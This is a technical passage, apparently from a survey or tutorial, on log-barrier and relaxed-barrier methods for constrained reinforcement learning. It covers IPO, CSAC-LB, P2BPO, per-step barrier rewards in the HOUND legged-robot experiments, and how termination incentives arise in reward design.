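ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The return is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. The only other constraints are that ρ is nonnegative and that the flow into each state equals the flow out, after accounting for starting states and discounting. These are also linear. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear program over ρ, and the m/t bound applies to barriers on its cost limits, provided some policy keeps every cost strictly below its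 limit. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

The same problem is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 only if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and it turns left with probability p at each, so its expected reward is p². Averaging the policies p = 0 and p = 1 gives p = 0.5, which has an expected reward of 0.25. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second, so its expected reward is 0.5.

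A table of ρ needs an entry for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Milosevic and colleagues note that the linear program is not applicable once a network represents the policy. However, the linear structure still helps. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the return of a parameterised policy falls short of the best possible return by at most the sum of three terms:

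- m/t, as in the classical bound;
- an error for what the policy class cannot represent, multiplied by 1 plus the sum of the implied multipliers;
- a constant times the length of the barrier objective's remaining gradient.

This bound applies to the true return, and its last term disappears at any stationary point. But its assumptions require the policy to keep exploring, and common policies for discrete actions, including those with neural networks, lose the required property as they become deterministic, unless the designer restricts their parameters. Working near the limit also affects the second term, because a small slack means a large multiplier, which magnifies the policy class's error.

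A log barrier can also solve a decision problem that has no safety limits. *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem with Log Barrier Function* (Lee, Yang and Park, 2026) puts the barrier on the constraints of another linear program, whose unknowns Q(s, a) are the returns that follow each action under the best policy. The constraints require each Q(s, a) to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of Q at the next state, for every possible next action. The implied multipliers then approximate the occupancy measure of the best policy, and a policy built from them loses at most the barrier weight times the number of inequalities, which is the m/t bound again. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 1,600 inequalities, so a weight of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 1.6.

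The error in Q also has a lower bound proportional to the weight, so the barrier method never gives an exact answer. These proofs apply only when values are stored in a table. In tests with neural networks, the barrier version of DDPG, a standard algorithm, did better than the original on four simulated robots and showed no clear advantage on a fifth.

### IPO's original experiments

Liu and colleagues published IPO at the AAAI conference in 2020. They tested it on four simulated tasks and averaged ten runs with different random seeds.

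| Task | Reward for | Cost counts | Limit on discounted total | Limit on average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | Collecting apples | Bombs collected | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Point-Circle | Running round a circle | Leaving a safe region | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Running | Exceeding a speed of 1 | 50 | – |
| Mars-Rover | Reaching a destination quickly | Falling into a hole | – | 0.01 |

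Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO, which solves an approximate constrained problem at each update, and with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method. Under limits on discounted cost, IPO ended with higher reward and lower cost than CPO, although CPO converged faster. PDO matched IPO on Point-Gather, but its results varied more during training. It was the worst method on Point-Circle, and on HalfCheetah-Safe it met the limit but earned the lowest reward. Liu and colleagues attributed the Point-Circle result to a bad choice of starting multiplier and learning rate, despite a grid search. CPO does not handle limits on average cost per step, so PDO was the only other constrained method tested on them, and it sometimes settled on a policy that broke the limit. IPO also met two limits at once in a version of Point-Gather with a second kind of object to avoid.

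The paper's advice on t is based on its Point-Gather runs, in which a larger t gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence. If that pattern holds, a designer can find t by binary search, raising it when the policy is too cautious and lowering it when the policy exceeds the cost limit. Liu and colleagues usually start the search at the largest discounted return, and they report finding a good value within a few trials that also works for other limits on the same task. But each trial is a training run, and the starting rule scales t in the wrong direction. If every reward is multiplied by 10, the barrier weight must be ten times larger to leave the best policy unchanged, so t must be ten times smaller, but the rule makes it ten times larger.

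More recent results are less favourable. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran OmniSafe's IPO on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds each. Its average cost late in training exceeded the limit on eight of them. Some excesses were small, such as 25.6 on a swimming robot, but the cost reached 34.7 on a task where a car must press buttons. On a hopping robot, IPO slightly exceeded the limit and still had a return of only 186, against 1,692 for the paper's new method. The comparison was run by the developers of a rival method, and OmniSafe's IPO uses a capped weight instead of a true logarithm. Even so, the results show that a barrier on expected total cost, in ordinary use, does not reliably keep even the average cost within its limit. Ni and Kamgarpour did get IPO to stay within its limits in a small grid world, after tuning its step size by hand.

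### Is unused allowance a waste?

Liu and colleagues also tested Point-Gather with the limit loosened from 0.1 to 1. The untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, so it already satisfied the new limit. During training, CPO's average bomb count rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. Each earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, TRPO for CPO and PPO for IPO. The different base algorithms may explain part of the gap in bombs.

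A CMDP gives no credit for cost below the limit, so the lower figure that they present as an advantage of IPO isn't one by the terms of the problem. Two policies with equal reward are equally good solutions at 0.25 bombs and at 1. The barrier still gives some credit because its weight never reaches zero. At t = 20, a slack of 0.75 gives a weight of 0.067, so the learner keeps avoiding bombs as long as avoiding each one lowers its reward by less than 0.067 units. This is a useful tie-breaker if bombs are bad in themselves and avoiding them barely reduces reward. A designer who cares about every bomb could also make that preference explicit by including a small penalty for bombs in the reward.

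When the limit is a budget, such as the energy in a battery, the amount left unused is a poor measure of how much reward the policy has lost. Suppose each extra unit of cost would earn λ more reward, all the way to the limit. The barrier's best policy then leaves 1/(tλ) units unused, so it loses 1/t in reward whatever the value of λ. At t = 20, the policy leaves 0.5 units unused if each would earn 0.1 more reward, and 0.005 units if each would earn 10, but it loses 0.05 units of reward in both cases. A large unused allowance can therefore mean that the allowance was worth little, although it can also mean that training stopped at a poor local optimum.

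Milosevic and colleagues object to the loss itself, which they call regularisation bias, and cite IPO as a practical example. Their alternative penalises an update only if it would use up more than a set share of the remaining slack. The policy can then get ever closer to the limit without a permanent offset, which suits a limit meant as a budget. A designer who wants a safety margin has a different problem with IPO, because the margin 1/(tλ) depends on the Lagrange multiplier λ, which nobody knows before training. Lowering the cost limit d is a more direct way to choose the margin.

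## How can a barrier be used when the constraint is already broken?

The log barrier works only while the slack is positive, and a new policy often starts with negative slack because its random parameters make it act more or less at random. In Point-Gather, for example, the untrained policy was far over the original limit of 0.1 bombs, so log z was undefined.

Two quick fixes make things worse. Continuing to use IPO's gradient formula encourages higher cost once the slack is negative. Clipping the barrier at a large finite penalty also fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* that the clipped curve is flat, so the penalty gives the learner no gradient for reducing the violation.

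### Reducing cost first

A repair that does work is to set the reward aside for a while. As long as any slack is negative, the learner changes the policy only to reduce cost, and it returns to the barrier objective once every slack is positive. (A designer can also start with a looser limit and tighten it during training.)

This is reasonable with one constraint, although the learner should continue until it has some margin. If it switches to the barrier at the first feasible policy, it starts where the barrier is steepest. At t = 20, a slack of 0.001 gives a weight of 50 on cost.

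With many constraints, the learner may rarely optimize the reward. Suppose a policy narrowly satisfies ten limits, but sampling noise makes each one look broken in 10% of batches. If the errors are independent, all ten look satisfied in only 35% of batches, so the learner ignores the reward in about two thirds of its updates, compared with a tenth for a single constraint. Constraints can also conflict. For example, a robot that lifts its feet higher to clear obstacles may exceed a torque limit. The learner then needs weights to combine the violations, even though separate constraints were supposed to avoid the need to choose weights.

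CPO has similar trouble. According to *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024), CPO needs extra interaction with the environment to recover from an infeasible start and is hard to implement with several constraints. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2024) uses a different barrier for its robot's rewards, partly to avoid the additional algorithms that IPO needs after a violation.

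### The relaxed log barrier

Their choice, the relaxed log barrier, has a finite value and a useful slope at every slack. The designer picks a small distance δ. Above δ the logarithm is unchanged, and at or below δ a quadratic replaces it:

B(z; δ) = log z, if z > δ

B(z; δ) = log δ − ½[((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1], if z ≤ δ

The two pieces agree in value, slope and curvature where they meet:

| | Logarithm | Quadratic | Both at z = δ |
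|---|---|---|---|
| Value | log z | log δ − ½[((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] | log δ |
| Slope | 1/z | (2δ − z)/δ² | 1/δ |
| Curvature | −1/z² | −1/δ² | −1/δ² |

This is the same quadratic that Newton's method would fit to the logarithm at z = δ. With δ = 0.1, the relaxed barrier has these values:

| Slack z | log z | Relaxed barrier | Slope of relaxed barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 | 10 |
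| 0 | −∞ | −3.80 | 20 |
| −0.1 | undefined | −6.30 | 30 |

The slope keeps growing outside the limit, so a worse violation produces a stronger push back. Suppose the vehicle starts at a speed of 1.5, above its limit of 1. Its objective is x + αB(1 − x; δ), where the weight α replaces 1/t. With α = δ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, three updates take its speed from 1.5 to 1.2, 1.05 and then 0.975, which is back inside the limit. The objective included the reward throughout.

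### From planning to learning

The relaxed barrier comes from optimisation and control. Feller and Ebenbauer (2015), in *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems*, trace the quadratic version to two earlier works. They credit Hauser and Saccon's *A barrier function method for the optimization of trajectory functionals with constraints* (2006) with extending it to higher powers and applying it to trajectory optimisation, in which a program uses a model of a machine to plan its movements. Hauser and Saccon reduced both α and δ over successive rounds, so that the solutions approached that of the original constrained problem. They reported that the quadratic already worked well in practice.

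Like a learner with a random policy, a planner may have to start from behavior that breaks the constraint. In *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots*, Grandia, Farshidian and colleagues (2019) planned the movements of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, under a friction limit that kept the sideways force at each foot to at most 0.7 times the force pressing it into the ground. Their planner repeatedly simulates the robot under revised commands, and the simulated forces can exceed the limit. The relaxed barrier is still defined for those trajectories. It also caps the penalty's curvature, which keeps the planner's quadratic approximation usable near the limit. The robot walked stably with as few as 15 new plans per second.

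Planners that sample trajectories at random have even less control over where they start. *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024) and *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) use the relaxed barrier because it tolerates infeasible trajectories. In reinforcement learning, *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) uses the same formula to train a one-legged hopping robot with PPO.

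Feller and Ebenbauer analyze how well a relaxed barrier still enforces constraints when the system is linear and its model is exact. If δ is small enough, their controller can still satisfy every constraint from a given feasible starting state. They can also make the system settle from any starting state, but then they can't guarantee that it satisfies the constraints on the way. As a compromise, they can choose the barrier so that, for a certain set of starting states, violations stay below a tolerance fixed in advance. A reinforcement learner usually has no exact model from which to calculate such a tolerance.

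### What the relaxation gives up

A true log barrier can outweigh any finite reward because its slope is unbounded near the limit. The relaxed barrier has a slope of only 2/δ at the limit. With weight α, the penalty there rises by 2α/δ per unit of cost, so the learner will break the constraint if doing so gains more reward than that per unit.

Let g be the reward gained per extra unit of cost. At the optimum, g equals the price αB′(z), where B′ is the slope of the barrier. There are three cases:

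- If g is below α/δ, the optimum has slack z = α/g, exactly as with the true barrier.
- If g is between α/δ and 2α/δ, the slack is z = δ(2 − gδ/α), which lies between 0 and δ.
- If g exceeds 2α/δ, the same formula gives a negative slack, so the best policy breaks the constraint.

For the vehicle with α = δ = 0.1, the threshold is 2. Multiplying its reward by g gives these speeds:

| Reward per unit of speed, g | Speed with true log barrier | Speed with relaxed barrier |
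|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.80 |

The relaxed log barrier is therefore a soft constraint, as Kim, Lee and Park also call it. According to Grandia and colleagues, a relaxed barrier with δ above zero can still produce the optimal solution, provided the penalty's gradient exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. That multiplier is usually unknown before training, so a designer cannot be sure in advance that α/δ is large enough.

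The threshold also affects tuning. Reducing the weight α sharpens a true barrier, which moves the vehicle closer to the limit but keeps it inside. With a relaxed barrier and δ still at 0.1, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the penalty's slope at the limit from 2 to 0.2, and the vehicle's best speed becomes 1.8, which is over the limit. To sharpen a relaxed barrier safely, the designer has to shrink δ at least as fast as α. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) does this in a method for training language models on several objectives at once. It sets the weight to σ and δ to σ², so the slope at the limit is 2/σ, which rises from 2 to 200 as σ falls from 1 to 0.01.

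### CSAC-LB and the linear extension

A straight line can also replace the logarithm near the limit. Kervadec et al. (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, introduced this version for neural networks that segment images, so that training would not need a feasible start. With slack z, the term added to the objective is

(1/t) log z, if z ≥ 1/t²

tz + (1/t) log(1/t²) − 1/t, if z < 1/t²

Both pieces have slope t where they meet, but the curvature jumps from −t³ to zero. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020) raises t during training, as in the classical barrier method. In reinforcement learning, *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same extension and derives its implied multiplier, which is 1/(tz) on the logarithmic part and t everywhere beyond it. The penalty for a violation therefore grows by t per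 unit of cost, however large the violation.

Zhang and colleagues built the linear extension into Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. Their method, CSAC-LB, adds a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted future cost Q_c(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate toward the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate at the next step. CSAC-LB applies the penalty to Q_c(s, a) for every state in a training batch, whereas IPO applies it to one average cost for the whole batch.

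Zhang and colleagues also changed the shape of the barrier to avoid the loss of reward that the ordinary barrier causes inside the limit. CSAC-LB computes how far the estimated cost exceeds the limit, v = max(0, Q_c − d), and evaluates the linearly extended barrier at a slack of 1 − v. Until the estimated cost passes the limit, the slack is 1, so the penalty is log 1 = 0 and has no slope.

This change can let the vehicle settle above its speed limit of 1, because the penalty rises slowly just past the limit. Its slope there is only 1/t, and increases to t as the excess v approaches 1. At t = 2, the setting in the paper's experiments, the slope starts at 0.5 and reaches 2 when the excess is 0.75. A vehicle that gains a reward of 1 per unit of speed would settle at 1.5, where the slope equals 1. Raising t to 10 would move the vehicle to 1.9, because the barrier is now one unit beyond the limit.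 That one-unit shift would matter little with a limit of 25, but it is large compared with a limit of 1.

In the 2024 experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and a simulated four-legged robot had to minimise energy use while keeping its speed within 20% of a target. The experiments compared CSAC-LB with SAC using a fixed penalty of 30, a Lagrangian version of SAC, and WCSAC, which constrains the worst outcomes instead of the average. Each method had five training runs per task. On the first task, SAC and WCSAC had fewer violations but stayed near the start. CSAC-LB and the Lagrangian method both learned to reach the goal, but the Lagrangian method later got worse. Only CSAC-LB learned to walk at both target speeds, 0.375 and 0.9 metres per second, and only its policy transferred successfully to the real robot. None of the other methods used a barrier,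 so the results do not separate the effect of the barrier's shape from that of using a penalty in general.

The version published in a journal a year later adds a safeguard against underestimating cost, which can make an unsafe action look safe. Zhang and colleagues (2025) train two cost critics and use the larger estimate. They report high returns with strict adherence to the constraints.

### The permeable barrier of P2BPO

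Dey and colleagues, who developed P2BPO, use a smooth curve called softplus instead of a logarithm. For a slack z, the penalty is

(1/β) log(1 + e^(−βz))

Far outside the limit, this penalty is almost equal to the size of the violation, and far inside it is almost zero. At the limit it is (log 2)/β, or 0.07 when β = 10. Dey and colleagues call the barrier permeable because a little of the penalty also applies on the safe side, though a larger β reduces it. In their illustration, a learner crosses a grid with a limit of 2 hazards. A path through 2 hazards gets a small penalty, while paths through 0 or 1 get almost none.

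The slope of softplus never exceeds 1, so P2BPO multiplies the excess cost by a weight χ. The weight starts low, rises in proportion to the violation while the policy is over the limit, and falls while the policy is under it. Lagrangian methods update their multipliers the same way, so P2BPO is better described as a Lagrangian method with a smoothed penalty than as a log barrier.

Dey and colleagues prove that the optimal value of their objective is within m(log 2)/β of the constrained optimum, for m constraints. The part of this result that holds generally is that the best policy under the penalised objective earns at most m(log 2)/β less reward than the best feasible policy, because the best feasible policy's penalty is at most (log 2)/β per constraint. Zhang and colleagues state a bound of zero for CSAC-LB, which follows by the same reasoning because feasible policies there incur no penalty.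 Neither result limits how far the policy exceeds its cost limit. For example, the vehicle that settles at 1.5 under CSAC-LB's penalty loses no reward compared with the best legal speed, but only because it exceeds the speed limit.

P2BPO did well in experiments. Dey and colleagues compared nine algorithms on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using three seeds. P2BPO's average cost was within the limit on seven tasks and 27 on the other. IPO exceeded the limit on seven, with a cost of 143 on a task where a car presses buttons. On each of the seven tasks where P2BPO met the limit, it had the highest return of any algorithm that did so. Its lead was sometimes small. On a task with a running ant, its return was 992, against 983 for a Lagrangian version of PPO. On the car task, staying within the limit left P2BPO with a return of −0.2, so it had learned almost nothing useful.

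### Large violations and noisy estimates

How fast the penalty grows outside the limit matters most early in training, when violations are large. The table gives the weight on cost for three extensions of the same barrier, all with α = 1/t = 0.1. The first and third also use δ = 0.1. Feller and Ebenbauer suggest the exponential extension as an alternative for avoiding large violations.

| Slack | Quadratic | Linear | Exponential |
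|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 2.7 |
| −0.1 | 3 | 10 | 7.4 |
| −1 | 12 | 10 | about 60,000 |
| −10 | 102 | 10 | about 10⁴⁴ |

At these settings, the linear extension pushes harder against small violations and the quadratic pushes harder against large ones. The quadratic can also stop a learner that the linear extension cannot. If the reward were 12 per unit of speed, the linear extension's penalty of 10 per unit would never be enough, and the vehicle would accelerate for as long as training continued. Under the quadratic, it would settle at a speed of 2. With several constraints, the quadratic gives the most weight to the worst violation. Excesses of 10 and 0.1 get weights of 102 and 3, while the linear extension gives both a weight of 10.

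Noisy slack estimates affect the linear extension and the relaxed barrier differently when they fall on both sides of the limit. If the delivery robot's true slack is 0.02 and t = 20, two batches with errors of 0.05 in opposite directions give estimates of −0.03 and 0.07. The linear extension assigns these weights of 20 and 0.7, which average about 10, although the weight at the true slack is 2.5. The relaxed barrier with δ = 0.1 assigns 1.15 and 0.65, which average 0.9, exactly its weight at the true slack. The errors cancel because both estimates fall in the quadratic part of the barrier, where the slope changes at a constant rate. The relaxed barrier is therefore more stable, but it is also weaker, with a weight of only 1 at the limit.

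The linear extension is steadier when the violation is large. Its weight stays at 20 whatever the slack estimate, while the quadratic's weight is 51 at a slack of −10 and changes by 10 if the estimate is off by 2. The larger weight also amplifies noise in the cost gradient. A common safeguard is to cap the length of each gradient step, which prevents a single bad batch from ruining the policy. But when the cost term is fifty times larger than the reward term, the capped step points almost entirely towards lower cost, so the learner is in effect reducing cost first again.

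## What changes when the barrier is paid as a reward at every step?

IPO takes one logarithm per constraint, of the slack left by the policy's average total cost. A per-step barrier reward takes a logarithm at every time step, of the slack zₖ = d − cₖ at that step, and adds it to the reward. The learner then maximises

E[ (r₀ + (1/t) log z₀) + γ(r₁ + (1/t) log z₁) + γ²(r₂ + (1/t) log z₂) + … ]

Adding the barrier to the reward at every step is easier to program than IPO, and it has worked on real robots. But it solves a different problem, and it can give the learner an incentive to end an episode early.

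### The log of an average and the average of a log

Suppose the cost at each step is 0 or 0.98 with equal chance, and the limit is 1. The average cost is 0.49, so a barrier on the average is log 0.51 = −0.67. The slacks at individual steps are 1 and 0.02, and the average of their logarithms is ½(log 1 + log 0.02) = −1.96. A steady cost of 0.49 would give −0.67 under both barriers. The per-step barrier therefore penalizes switching between 0 and 0.98 as much as a steady cost of 0.86.

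The average of the logarithms can never be higher than the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm curve bends downwards (Jensen's inequality). The two forms also weight cost differently. With t = 1, the return-level barrier weights it by 1/0.51 = 1.96 at every step, while the per-step barrier weights it by 1 where the cost is 0 and by 50 where it is 0.98. The per-step form therefore concentrates on near-misses, which the return-level form averages with the safer steps. Rare near-misses still add little to the total. If the cost is 0.98 at one step in a hundred and 0 otherwise, the return-level barrier is −0.010 and the per-step barrier is −0.039.

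The per-step form no longer solves the CMDP, which limits only the expected total. Suppose the vehicle earns 3 per unit of speed by day and 1 by night, and its top speed is 2. If its average speed must be at most 1, the best policy drives at 2 all day and parks all night, for an average reward of 3. With a per-step barrier at the same limit and t = 10, the vehicle drives at 0.97 by day and 0.90 by night, for an average reward of 1.9. A sharper barrier raises the average reward only towards 2, because it approximates a speed limit of 1 at every step.

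Whether that is a loss depends on what the limit is for. A joint that breaks above a certain speed needs a limit at every step. A per-step barrier would be needlessly strict for the electric car, which has to limit only its total energy use.

The true logarithm is rarely usable as a per-step reward. Policies for continuous actions usually draw each action from a bell curve, which gives every speed some probability, so eventually a step has negative slack, where the logarithm is undefined. The relaxed log barrier avoids this problem by replacing the logarithm with a quadratic when the slack is below δ.

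### A simpler learner

A policy-gradient learner normally trains a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state, and uses it to calculate advantages. IPO also needs predictions for each cost. Kim, Oh and colleagues, who used a version of IPO on their legged robots, report that these cost predictions and the cost advantages account for most of the extra computation. They kept this computation small by using a single network with one output per constraint. With ten constraints, that network had 0.1 million parameters, compared with 1 million for ten separate networks.

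A per-step barrier is part of the reward, so the ordinary critic learns to predict it and any standard algorithm can maximise it. A return-level barrier can't be split into per-step rewards, because the logarithm of a total is not a sum of terms for individual steps.

The per-step form also avoids the bias that sampling noise caused in IPO's weight. A simulator gives the exact slack at each step, so the average of the logarithms over a batch is unbiased. This average can still be noisy, because a few steps at or beyond the limit may contribute most of the total.

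### The HOUND experiments

Kim, Lee and Park used a per-step barrier to train HOUND, a 45 kg four-legged robot, and its successor HOUND2. Their aim was to guide the style of movement, and they did not try to enforce the limits strictly. Each constrained quantity C has a lower and an upper bound, and contributes

0.1 × [ B(C − d_lower; δ) + B(d_upper − C; δ) ]

to the reward at every step, where B is the relaxed log barrier. The weight is 0.1 for every quantity, and only the bounds and δ differ. These are the settings for walking on four legs:

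| Quantity | Permitted range | δ | Penalty per unit at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait timing | At least −0.6 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Foot height relative to target (m) | At least −0.08 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Joint angle from normal pose | Roll ±30°, hip ±45°, knee −72° to 45° | 0.08 rad | 2.5 |
| Body height (m) | 0.52 to 0.66 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Error in commanded velocity (m/s or rad/s) | ±0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Body roll and pitch rates (rad/s) | ±0.3 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
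| Vertical velocity (m/s) | ±0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Joint speed (rad/s) | ±8 | 2 | 0.1 |

The last column is 0.2/δ, the slope of the relaxed barrier at the limit. Since the weights are equal, δ sets the relative importance of each constraint, as weights do in an ordinary reward. Exceeding any limit by its own δ adds a penalty of about 0.25, so a foot 1 cm too low counts about as much as a velocity error 0.2 m/s too large. Kim, Lee and Park set most δ values to 10–30% of the permitted range. They used about 4% for joint angles, to keep the legs out of awkward poses, and 50% for body motion, where a sharper penalty could have hindered movement.

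With two bounds, the barrier also favours some values within the range over others. At a velocity error of 0.2 m/s, halfway to the upper bound, the two logarithms have slopes of 5 and 1.67 in opposite directions. Multiplying the difference by the weight of 0.1 gives a reward gradient of 0.33 per m/s towards the commanded velocity, so the velocity constraint also rewards doing the task. For roll and pitch rates, δ is so large that the penalty from the nearer bound is always quadratic.

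The gait variable follows a sine wave for each foot. It is positive when the foot is on the ground or in the air on schedule, and negative when the foot is off schedule. A bound of 0 would fix the schedule exactly, with each foot on the ground for half the cycle. The bound of −0.6 lets each foot spend 30 to 70% of the cycle on the ground.

Kim, Lee and Park compared this method with a baseline that used ordinary rewards from earlier work, without a barrier or a predefined gait. They adjusted the baseline's reward for time in the air to suit the same stance and swing times. They trained each method ten times with different random seeds and tested each policy from 100 random starting conditions.

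In the walking test, the robot had to accelerate for one second and then hold 1 m/s. The barrier policies reached the target position after fewer training iterations, on four legs and on two. The baseline learned to stand, then to walk, and stopped improving a little short of the target. In the climbing test, step heights increased to 69 cm during training. A policy passed a height if the robot climbed three such steps in time in more than half its attempts. After 3,000 iterations, the barrier policies passed the highest steps they had trained on, at every commanded speed from 0.3 to 1.5 m/s. The baseline failed at low speeds, then got worse with further training and ended up standing still.

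This comparison can't show how much the barrier itself contributed, because the barrier policies also had a gait schedule, an explicit target for foot height and a second critic, which the baseline lacked. Kim, Lee and Park credit the foot-height term for the climbing result. An ordinary quadratic penalty on the same quantities might have done as well, but they did not test one.

On real hardware, HOUND climbed a 58 cm step and HOUND2 a 67 cm step (0.96 times its leg length), each in all five attempts. The best earlier result cited for a four-legged robot without cameras or other sensors for seeing the terrain was 25 cm, or 0.59 leg lengths. HOUND also galloped at 4.67 m/s on a treadmill, walked on three legs, ran on two at 3.6 m/s and carried a 7.5 kg load on two legs. Each task had its own policy, with some retuning of δ or the ordinary rewards.

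The loose gait bound helped when a robot walked on three legs. Two of the feet made up for the missing one by staying down longer, for 0.46 seconds, within the permitted range of 0.22 to 0.50 seconds. These tests show what the robots could do, but not how often they left the permitted ranges.

Kim, Lee and Park also halved and doubled the δ values and tested the policies in 2,000 simulated environments. Velocity tracking hardly changed, although they warn that extreme values distort the movement, for instance by making the robot lift its feet too high. The test measured tracking error, not constraint violations, so it would not have shown whether doubling δ loosened the limits.

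### Separate critics and the weight that cancels

HOUND's learner has one critic for the barrier reward and one for the ordinary reward. Each yields its own advantages, which the learner standardises before adding them together:

standardised advantage = (advantage − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

Multiplying the whole barrier reward by ten multiplies its advantages, their mean and their standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels when the advantages are normalized. Raising the common weight from 0.1 to 1 should therefore produce nearly the same policy. The cancellation isn't perfect, because the size of the reward also affects how well the critic learns. Differences between the barrier terms do not cancel. The settings that matter are the bounds, the δ values and the mix of the two advantages, which Kim, Lee and Park weight equally.

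Standardising may also explain some of the insensitivity to δ. Far outside a limit, the quadratic penalty is roughly proportional to 1/δ². Halving every δ makes these penalties about four times larger, and standardising removes that common factor.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the penalty for a violation during training. Suppose a violation lowers the barrier advantage by 20. Early on, when violations are common and the standard deviation is 40, the normalised penalty is 0.5. Later, when most steps are within their limits and the standard deviation has fallen to 4, the same violation has a penalty of 5. Tightening the barrier as the policy improves may well help, but the learner is no longer maximising a fixed sum of reward and penalty, so a designer can't use the slope 2α/δ to predict whether the policy will break a limit.

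Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, avoid standardising the reward terms separately because doing so erases their relative scale. They subtract each term's mean but divide every term by the standard deviation of the sum. If the barrier and ordinary advantages are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 40 and 2, this rescales those deviations to about 1 and 0.05. The weight on the barrier then matters again, but the risk that large barrier penalties will outweigh the task reward also returns.

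Their method also removes the conflicting part of a regularising term's gradient when that term, such as a joint-limit cost, conflicts with the task. This would suit a safety limit badly, because a designer protecting the robot would want the limit to take priority over the task.

*APEX* (2025), which teaches legged robots to copy reference motions, provides some evidence for separate critics. With separate critics for style and task, the robots still tracked the motions accurately when the rewards were heavily rescaled, while versions with a single critic tracked them much less accurately. These experiments didn't use a barrier, but a relaxed barrier's penalties can vary in size just as much.

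### When ending the episode pays

Many simulated episodes end early if the robot falls. The logarithm is negative whenever the slack is below 1, so a per-step barrier can turn each further step into a loss. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 per step for walking and keeps a slack of 5 cm, and the barrier weight is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the outcome depends on the unit of length:

| Slack measured in | Barrier per step | Total per step | Walking forever | Falling at once |
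|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.1 log 0.05 = −0.30 | −0.10 | −10 | About 0 |
| Centimetres | 0.1 log 5 = +0.16 | +0.36 | +36 | About 0 |

The robot gets a higher return by falling in the first case and by walking in the second, although only the unit has changed. Converting metres to centimetres adds log 100 to every logarithm, which adds 0.46 to the reward at every step, so longer episodes gain more. With a return-level barrier, the same conversion adds the same constant to every policy's objective, so the gradient and the best policy do not change. The per-step constant is also harmless if every episode has the same length.

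HOUND's barrier adds a positive constant to the reward for some constraints and a negative one for others. When body height is at the middle of its range, each body-height term is 0.1 × 2 log 0.07 = −0.53 per step. A motionless joint contributes 0.1 × 2 log 8 = +0.42 per step.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, show the problem in a simple task. A controller with one parameter had to balance a pendulum. Costs penalized the pendulum's angle and the controller's effort, and the episode ended if the pendulum swung too far. Ending the episode created a false optimum, at which the controller tipped the pendulum over to avoid further costs. The false optimum disappeared when they added a bonus for every step survived, or replaced the costs with positive rewards. They also recommend penalizing termination.

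Adding a bonus of b to the reward at every step has the same effect on the choice of policy as subtracting a penalty of b/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.3 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 30 for falling.

A constant bonus that is too large causes the opposite problem. Suppose the episode ends when the robot reaches a goal worth 10, and standing still earns 0.2 per step once the bonus is included. Standing still forever is worth 20, so a robot that maximizes its return never goes to the goal. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, and tested the resulting policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave the best results. With no bonus, the learner had trouble discovering how to walk, and too large a bonus led it to neglect the other rewards.

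Kim, Lee and Park attribute their protection against early termination to separate critics. In their set-up, an episode ends when any part of the robot other than its calves and feet touches something, and the ordinary reward includes a penalty for this. Separate critics alone would not remove the incentive to end episodes early, because accurate predictions from two critics add up to what a single critic would predict. The protection probably comes from standardising the advantages, which stops large barrier penalties from outweighing the termination penalty.

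### Ending the episode as a penalty

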